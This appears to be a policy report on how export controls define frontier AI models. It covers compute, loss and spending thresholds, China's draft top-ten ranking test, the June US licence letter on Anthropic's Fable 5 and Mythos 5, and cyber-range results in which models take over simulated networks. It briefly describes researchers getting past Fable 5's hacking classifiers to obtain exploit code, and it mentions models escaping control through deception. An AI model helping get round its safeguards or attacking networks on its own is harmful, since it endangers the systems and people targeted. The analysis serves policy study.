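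Regulators may also have reasons to raise a threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that regulators may learn that the models it covers are fairly harmless, and that falling costs bring smaller companies above it. They note that machine-learning chips have doubled their performance per dollar about every two years. Epoch AI likewise concluded that a threshold must either rise over time or cover a large number of models.

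David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, made the smaller companies' case against a bill that Anthropic drafted with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In October he warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he said the leading models were trained with roughly 10²⁷ operations (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Four days later Kaplan reported that some frontier models used less than a tenth of that.

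Specialists also disagree about where to set a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, and the four that would ban training above a certain amount of compute set limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

California has left the question to a yearly review, the first due by 1 January 2027. The reviewers must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. An exporter would want the same three things from a control list entry, but frequent changes to the entry make it harder to tell before training whether it applies.

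### Indexing it

BIS could instead publish a formula, such as one that lowers the threshold by a factor of six every year. Developers could then calculate the threshold for a 2028 training run in advance, which would make planning much easier than it would be with irregular amendments.

Choosing the rate is difficult. If the true gain were fourfold a year, the threshold would be less than half the intended level after two years, and if it were 20-fold, the threshold would be about 11 times too high. The pace can also change abruptly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed figures OpenAI had published for 13 of its models and found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Larger training runs may explain some of this acceleration, but a formula fixed in 2025 could not have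 anticipated it.

### Adding other measures

Loss is one possible alternative to training compute as a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. Loss directly reflects gains from more efficient methods, so it avoids the main weakness of counting operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a commentator at METR, a group that tests AI models, thought loss a much better basis for such limits than compute alone.

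Kaplan replied that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, so GPT-4o and o3 would look alike under this measure too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, added that developers could game the measure. For example, a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text poorly.

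Loss would also be awkward to use in a control list. OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase, so another company's figure would not be comparable. Regulators would need a shared test text that no developer had trained on. Exporters would also learn a model's loss only after paying to pretrain it.

Spending is easier to audit than compute. A Michigan bill, House Bill 4668, has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. But spending thresholds also become outdated. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, just above the bill's second figure, and if efficiency improved sixfold a year, the same capability would cost less than $1 million a year later. A spending test also describes the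 developer rather than the item, so a distributor in Lyon that resells a model's weights would need to see the developer's accounts before it could classify the file.

Drafters who combine several measures have to decide whether to join them with "and" or "or", as BIS did with chips. With "or", a developer has to check every measure and may not know whether it needs a licence until the model is finished. With "and", a developer that plans to stay below the compute threshold knows before training that it will not need one. That keeps the early certainty that Heim and Koessler valued, but it exempts any model that reaches the frontier with fewer operations than the threshold, as some of Anthropic's did in 2026.

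## How does China's draft list single out frontier models?

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries published a draft export entry that covers an AI model if it meets any one of three tests. Two are numerical thresholds for training compute and model size. The third is whether the model ranks among the world's ten leading models, a test that neither the American nor the European list has ever contained.

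### Two Chinese regimes

China controls exports under two separate sets of laws. The Export Control Law of 2020 governs dual-use goods, services and technology, and works much like the American and European systems, with a control list, licences and end-use controls. The Ministry of Commerce's current licensing catalogue for these items, *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (商务部, 2025), applies from 1 January 2026.

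The older regime governs trade in technology under the Foreign Trade Law. The commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. These technologies need not have a military use. Until July 2025 the catalogue included traditional Chinese architectural techniques, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministries added technology for recommending content based on users' data.

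Announcement No. 48, from 商务部 (2026) and the science ministry, belongs to the technology trade regime. It is therefore not a dual-use list in the legal sense, although the commerce ministry justifies it partly on security grounds. The draft proposes 40 additions to that regime's catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. It controls know-how more than products. A Chinese company could still sell a finished AI chip abroad, for example, but would need a licence to sell the design.

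### The duty already in force

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The new entries become binding only when the ministries publish a final revision, but the announcement created a temporary duty that applied at once. Anyone exporting a technology in the draft must first register the transaction with the commerce ministry, including the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. The duty covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. It applies when:

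- a Chinese owner transfers the technology to someone abroad;
- a Chinese owner licenses it for use abroad;
- the technology's owner, or whoever controls it, becomes a foreign entity;
- the ministry notifies the exporter that it must register.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, then published models and licensed them abroad, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* by 玉渊谭天 (2026), an account linked to the state broadcaster.

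### Three ways to qualify

The model entry covers a model's weights, its checkpoints (copies saved during training), its source code and the know-how for training it. An exporter would need a licence if any one of these is true:

1. Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
2. The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. At the time of export, the model is in the world's top ten by public rankings, usage or similar measures.

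The draft names no models, but Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) points to two that pass the parameter test. IT之家's *70天超10款模型* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 2.4 trillion.

The compute test is harder for outsiders to apply. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 used 32 billion of its 1 trillion weights for each token, and DeepSeek-V3 also used only a small share. If K3 uses the same share as K2 and learned from 30 trillion tokens, its pretraining took about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a sixth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data would add to that. Qwen3.8-Max is slightly smaller, so the same assumptions give a slightly lower figure. Either model could easily be below the threshold, as some of the strongest models of 2026 were.

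Parameters are easier to check than operations, but they are a poor guide to ability, and a developer can choose the number. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, well below the threshold, yet *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the magazine South Wind Window, places it in the global top ten. A company planning a model with 2.1 trillion parameters could build one with 1.9 trillion instead and probably lose very little ability.

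K3 very likely met the ranking test when it came out in July, since it scored nearly as high as the latest American models. Whether it still does depends on how many models have overtaken it. Qwen3.8-Max is less certain, because the result depends on which ranking is used and how it counts different versions of a model. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have four versions of their models near the top, those versions alone can fill the ten places.

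Passing a test does not settle whether a model needs a licence, because the ministries exclude technology that is already public:

| Model | Parameters | Test met | Published weights? | Licence to export the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Parameters, probably ranking | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Parameters | Yes, for the open version | No, for the open version |
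| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Ranking, according to 荣 | Yes | No |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion | Parameters | No | Yes |

Of the models that 荣 discusses, only ERNIE 5.0 would need a licence. But publishing a model's weights does not exempt the other items in the entry. Moonshot would still need a licence to sell a foreign company its private training code for K3 or an unreleased checkpoint.

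### What a ranking test does

A ranking does not become outdated the way a fixed number does. When new models push old ones out of the top ten, the old ones are no longer controlled, and no one has to amend the catalogue. BIS tried something similar with a threshold in 4E091 that rose with the best open-weight model, but it still expressed ability as a number of operations.

The drawback of ranking models by usage is that exporters cannot be sure in advance whether they will need a licence. Suppose a developer agrees to install a closed-weight model at a bank in Dubai, and the model ranks twelfth when negotiations begin. The developer then cuts its prices and gains customers, so the model ranks ninth on the day of delivery. The developer now needs a licence, even though the model has not changed.

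China's licensing procedure makes this worse. An exporter of restricted technology needs a letter of intent from the government before starting substantive negotiations. Officials have 30 working days to decide on that letter and another 15 to examine the signed contract, about nine weeks in all. Nine Chinese companies released ten models between June and mid-August, according to a Seoul Economic Daily report relayed by IT之家, so the ranking could change several times during one application.

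Usage is also a doubtful measure of what a model can do. In August, *中国产品包揽全球大模型调用量前五* (第一财经, 2026) reported that Chinese products held the top five places in the world by number of calls, or requests from users' software. In October, *DeepSeek一款大模型单周调用量，登顶全球第一* (郑, 2026) reported that a DeepSeek model ranked first for the week. Price explains much of this. On one set of agent tasks that IT之家 cites, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.06 a task and scored 53, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cost $2.34 and scored 63. The list can therefore restrict a cheap, popular model but not a stronger, more expensive one that has fewer than 2 trillion parameters and took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

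Companies can also influence where they rank. In April 2025 a specially tuned version of Meta's Llama 4 came second in a popular ranking based on users' votes. The downloadable version later came 32nd. A developer that wanted to avoid needing a licence could instead enter a weaker configuration or not enter at all. This is likely to be rare, because most Chinese developers have good commercial reasons to rank high, but it would make most sense for a company with one large foreign buyer.

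The ministries could prevent some of this by specifying a single ranking. The best-known rankings, such as Artificial Analysis for test scores and OpenRouter for usage, belong to American companies. If the ministries chose one of these, an American company's decisions about which tests to include would help determine which Chinese exports need a licence.

The ranking test has a deeper problem if its purpose is safety, because the danger a model poses depends on what it can do, not on how it compares with other models. If 15 models could find serious flaws in banking software, the test would cover only ten of them.

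### Data, agents and hacking tools

Some entries classify models by their training data. The draft prohibits the export of models trained on China's "core data" and restricts the export of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Both terms come from the Data Security Law of 2021. Core data concerns national security, critical parts of the economy and major public interests, while important data is a wider class that each sector and region is supposed to identify. A small medical model trained on sensitive population records could therefore need a licence when a far more capable general model does not. Officials would depend on the developer's records, as with the synthetic data rule in 4E091.

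The entry for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, sets its own scores. 荣 lists three abilities, any one of which is enough:

| Ability | Scale | Required scores |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Splits a task into 20 or more steps | 80% accuracy in splitting the task, 90% success on the steps |
| Teamwork | 60 or more agents working at once | 85% consistency, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent |
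| Tool use | 200 or more outside tools | 90% accuracy in choosing a tool, 90% success when combining three or more |

These scores are less demanding than they look. If an agent succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it finishes a 20-step chain about 12 per cent of the time. A team of 60 agents would qualify even if it were slower than a single agent.

The percentages also mean little without a fixed set of tasks, and 荣's account mentions none. An agent might complete 92 per cent of the steps in booking a trip but 60 per cent of those in repairing a large program. Two laboratories using different tasks could test the same product honestly and disagree about whether it needs a licence.

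An agent can also qualify by meeting all of three conditions. It must plan at least 20 steps ahead or coordinate at least ten agents, control at least ten units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds, and beat 90 per cent of people on standard game benchmarks. 荣 reads this as a control on military technology that may also cover game-playing systems such as Tencent's Juewu, which plays the mobile game *Honor of Kings*. Tencent could still sell the game abroad, but might need a licence to sell the decision-making engine behind it.

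The draft would also ban the export of an agent that reaches the same scores if it is specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. This combines a capability threshold with a test of the agent's function. A developer that markets a general agent to both the army and shops would have to argue about which use is the main one.

Two entries in the draft cover the same area as the intrusion software controls. One prohibits exporting technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and the other restricts exporting technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. This separates attack from research more clearly than the 2013 Wassenaar wording did, but a security firm would still need a licence to share its flaw-finding system with a foreign partner. A general model that writes exploits as readily as other code does not clearly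 fall under either entry.

### Chips and clusters

The draft restricts technology for designing processors, flash memory and working memory. 荣 reports that the criteria include manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres or below, floating-point capability, and advanced packaging. He considers these criteria broad enough to cover designs from most of China's leading chip companies, including Huawei's HiSilicon and the memory maker CXMT.

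The entries for computing clusters start at 10,000 accelerator cards and cover the technology for linking them, scheduling their communication and keeping a training run going when some of them fail. This threshold counts cards regardless of their speed, so 10,000 slow cards would reach it but 9,000 much faster ones would not. The American limit on remote access instead adds up each chip's total processing performance.

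### Access is not a transfer

A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua, the state news agency, that whether a sale abroad counts as an export depends on whether restricted technology leaves China (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Customers abroad can use a restricted model without a licence through an API (a connection between their software and the developer's), an app, a website or an online subscription, or by running a light version on their own device.

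If a bank in Malaysia uses ERNIE 5.0 by sending questions to Baidu's servers in China, there is no technology export. If Baidu installs the model on the bank's own servers, Baidu needs a licence. Baidu could also run the model on its own cloud in Malaysia, and the ministry says such lower-risk cases may get an automatic licence.

The line resembles the one BIS drew in 4E091, which let foreign customers buy a model's answers but not its weights. Both have the same loophole, because a foreign developer can train its own model on those answers. China's line is also less restrictive than some observers had expected. In July, *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* (Hsiao, 2026) described Beijing as edging towards limits on foreign access to its best models.

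Models that were already open are exempt, but a company that wants to publish a restricted model in future would need an automatic licence, as 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) notes. The spokesperson described this as approval more or less on filing. Even so, Chinese officials would learn of a major release before the public does and could refuse it. American developers, by contrast, need no permission to publish their weights.

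### Safety, sovereignty or bargaining

China's Ministry of Commerce calls the revision routine. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson says that the measures target no country, that the government consulted leading companies, and that the measures are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The spokesperson gives the example of malicious code, which could help attackers break into infrastructure or military systems.

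That reason fits the entry on malicious code well but the model entry poorly. A 2-trillion-parameter model is no more dangerous in a foreign customer's data centre than it would be if its developer published it online, yet the ministry makes it easier to publish a model than to supply it to a foreign customer. The spokesperson also promises easier terms for exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

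荣's explanation fits the text better. He traces the draft to Manus, a start-up that had left China for Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for more than $2 billion, Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. The government had to use a foreign investment review to stop the sale. Under the registration duty, a similar company would have to report a foreign takeover in advance, and under the final catalogue it would need a licence if its technology met one of the tests.

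Other commentators emphasise the rivalry with the United States. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as a way to hold on to tools that matter in that competition, and 荣 also thinks it gives China a bargaining position in talks on AI governance. Chan notes that the draft appeared while the two governments were making progress on AI safety talks and a system for notifying each other of serious incidents.

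玉渊谭天 rejects the idea that China is closing the door, and argues that numerical tests let companies classify their own technology without guessing what officials want. That is true of the 2-trillion threshold and, for a developer with good records, the 10²⁶-operation threshold, but not of the top-ten test. The account also quotes two lawyers who took part in the consultations. They said officials had repeatedly adjusted some of the AI entries over several months to follow the industry, and companies were now waiting for clearer instructions on applying them.

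## Can a government control one named model without a definition?

China's ministries wrote tests for frontier models without naming any. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department instead required a licence for two named models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and published no test. The requirement lasted 18 days.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. The US government tested Fable 5 before its release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that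 officials had approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round the classifiers. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to David Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein (2026) describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an official who called export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading.

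At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to export either model to any country or to release it to a foreign national anywhere, including its own employees in the United States. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

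Lutnick's written reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic thought the real issue was the bypass. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, the company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When Anthropic later repeated the test on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

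Within days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. CyberScoop reported that Katie Moussouris, who had helped the American delegation renegotiate the intrusion software entries, also signed an open letter calling on officials to "Free Fable".

The requirement ended in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick waived it for Mythos 5, but only for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because Commerce could list the organisations that would use it, whereas Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users and no such list.

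On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems in its models, tell officials about malicious use, and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, as *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5* reports.

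### Does using a hosted model export anything?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited two legal powers. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because of the risk that a foreign military intelligence service will get the item. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act covers interim controls for emerging technologies. Both apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. When a Canadian typed a question into Fable 5, the model's weights stayed on a server and the user received a few paragraphs of text.

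The regulations give Commerce little support for treating access to a model as an export. Inside the United States, a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS wrote in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one. BIS also left remote use uncontrolled in its older opinions on cloud software and in 4E091. Mayer Brown adds that Congress would hardly need the Remote Access Security Act if BIS could already control such use. BIS avoided the question again in November by attaching its data centre control to the chips.

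Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory may eventually gain much of what a copy of Fable 5's weights would give it through distillation, which means training its own model on Fable 5's answers. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy is imperfect, because developers now distil models routinely while reconstructing source code is laborious. But a distilled model is still a new model with different weights, and most of Fable 5's users were not building one.

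Rozenshtein suggests treating the model's answers as the controlled technology instead. An explanation of how to build an exploit might fall under the technology entry for intrusion software, and the developer clearly releases it to whoever asked. This would cover a small fraction of what people do with Fable 5. To stop all foreign use on that basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter did not take this approach, since it covered the models rather than particular outputs.

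The old rules applied most clearly to the smallest case, a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights. That engineer receives the technology, assuming weights count as technology. Rozenshtein warned that enforcing the rules in this case could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### Published criteria and review

Under section 744.22(b), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a license requirement on a company "individually by specific notice", without publishing criteria. BIS must find an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to, military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a country in either of two embargo groups. Lutnick extended the requirement to every foreign person, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Commerce could argue that Chinese or Russian agents can open an account from any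 country, but that argument would justify worldwide controls on almost any online service.

The emerging technology power has no list of countries, but it applies only to technology that the government has first identified as emerging, through a process that involves several departments and public comment. Six days after the letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process or claimed to be able to skip it. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) also asked whether open-weight models had the same ability and what criteria Commerce would use to end the requirement.

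Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). It had not gone through an interagency review, and he said none was required. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, such as one to export a machine tool, so the government checked this decision, which affected hundreds of millions of people, less formally than it checks an ordinary export.

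A company that receives such a letter can apply for a licence and can appeal within the Commerce Department. The appeal goes to the head of BIS, who in this case ranks below the official who signed the letter. Courts offer only a limited remedy because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger therefore mostly has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the constitution. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned against assuming that the letter would fail in court, since judges give the government leeway on national security.

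Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June because its staff in Canada had lost access to a model it had built its product on. The company claimed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later, which left the court little to block. The same could happen with any short-lived letter, so the legal questions may stay open for years.

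### What the method gains and loses

The letter worked quickly. CEPA, a policy institute, counts less than 24 hours between Amazon's complaint and the shutdown, whereas BIS needed about a year to close the gap that Nvidia's A800 had exposed. Developers also could not design around the letter because it applied to a model by name, whereas they can stay under a published limit by training a model with slightly fewer operations.

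Anthropic can, however, release another model. Its tests in June included Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, three versions of one model, and it would presumably not have needed a licence for a Fable 5.1 until Lutnick wrote again. He could have covered later versions in advance, but only by defining how similar a new model must be.

The government also did not have to agree with anyone on how to measure hacking ability. If it had set a test based on the Amazon demonstration, many models would have failed, including weaker ones that had been on sale for months. The Cato Institute argued that if such restrictions were lawful and necessary, the administration should have applied them to many models from other laboratories.

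This objection is strong but not conclusive. A weak model that writes one exploit has probably shown most of what it can do, but Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5 behind a barrier, and a gap in that barrier might expose much more than one exploit. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and that government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick had to decide before anyone had checked these claims, and a temporary restriction is a reasonable response to that uncertainty. An 18-day shutdown for American users, whom the letter did not cover, is harder to defend.

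William Reinsch, who ran US export controls in an earlier administration, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls encourage buyers to switch to foreign products and other countries to develop them, as happened with night vision equipment and commercial satellites. A business in Toronto that lost Fable 5 overnight could have moved to an open-weight Chinese model, which Commerce cannot switch off by sending a letter. Anthropic has since told users that it may collect data on their nationality, according to HSF Kramer, so a future letter might affect fewer Americans.

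Other developers learned very little about what would trigger a control on their own models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says such letters are usually private and concern particular buyers, and warns that one-off directives leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. This letter became public only because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained a copy. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that major policies now reach companies through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

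They did learn that the government might act. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release, but expressly created no licensing requirement. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed outside this process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that releasing a frontier model now takes the government's permission. But taking part in the testing before release had not protected Anthropic.

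As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them under one of its temporary codes, as it did for satellite image software in 2020. The control would still start at once, and every developer could read it. But BIS would have to identify those features first. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that the United States has no standard process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem.

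### Keeping labs in line

In October a White House official described export controls as a possible stick for dealing with AI companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who also handles relations with the laboratories for the White House's AI task force, then agreed, when asked, that they were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he pointed to earlier limits on exporting encryption and said that Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model. But the encryption limits were mostly published rules that applied to every exporter, so they support a different method from controlling one company's model.

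Michael's remark strengthened a suspicion critics had voiced since June. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. When the June letter arrived, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that using export controls selectively against a disfavoured firm is bad security policy, and Senator Mark Warner asked whether objective security concerns were driving the decision.

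The way the episode ended is some evidence against the idea that it was a punishment. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic fixed the bypass, although its dispute with the Pentagon was unresolved, and a government trying to hurt the company could have kept them. But he also obtained promises, unrelated to the bypass, about future models, and he can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks them. Whether Anthropic needs a licence therefore depends partly on how it behaves. An official could not easily use a list entry in the same way, because a threshold low enough to cover one company's model would usually cover its rivals' models too.

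## Could a control list define AI by what it can do?

Other developers could not tell from the letter that stopped two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 whether their own models would be stopped too. A published capability threshold would let them know, just as rocket makers know that a rocket able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres will face the strictest export rules. American and European lawmakers have already written capability-based definitions for AI, but not for export control.

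### Dangerous abilities in law

President Biden's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" is in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It covered models with a wide range of uses, at least tens of billions of parameters, and high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
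- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- escaping human control through deception.

Safeguards did not exempt a model, and a model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform this well.

The definition specified no tests or scores. Biden told the Commerce Department to work out the technical conditions, and until it did, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The biological threshold was low. If a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, a run of 10²³ costs about $140,000 at the same chip speed and rental price. Training ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about ten times as many operations as the biological threshold.

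Commerce never replaced these figures with a test, so nobody had to decide whether a given model was dangerous in the way the definition described. Even NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms in its report on open-weight models, though it noted that not every foundation model has dual-use abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that President Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office.

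Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest duties for general-purpose models depend on "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Like China's top-ten test, this standard changes as the leading models improve, and it is not tied to any particular danger. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the presumption stands unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk after considering its size, test results and number of users.

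Developers of designated models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, but they don't need permission to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. In practice, both laws relied mainly on a number of operations to determine which models they covered, but the EU lets a developer contest the designation with evidence about the model itself.

### How well can testers measure hacking?

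Hacking is the dangerous ability that governments can test best, because testers can run a simulated network on their own computers and see whether the model takes it over. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simpler exercises are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a target to find hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

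A real attack takes many steps in a row, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through alone. The Last Ones imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and its builders followed standard security practice and did not deliberately leave a way in.

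| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

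The Zero Energy results come from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). A technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Successful runs cost a median of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Both models formed and tested their own ideas about the network and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before on its ranges.

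These results are unusually clear, because two models always succeeded and one never did, but they don't measure what would happen to a real company. The testers switched off OpenAI's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The next version will test an outsider's break-in separately from an attack by someone who already has some access.

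OpenAI used its own capability definition to classify GPT-6.2 Astra. It rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. The British results support the rating. But the definition doesn't put numbers on "many" or "hardened", and before Astra's release OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule out the Critical level. A company can take precautions on that basis, but an exporter filling in a customs form needs a yes-or-no answer.

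### Biology is harder to test

The AI Security Institute also tests models on chemistry and biology, where much of the evidence comes from written questions. In 2025 the Virology Capabilities Test asked expert virologists about practical laboratory problems in their own specialities. The experts averaged about 22 per cent with internet access, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent.

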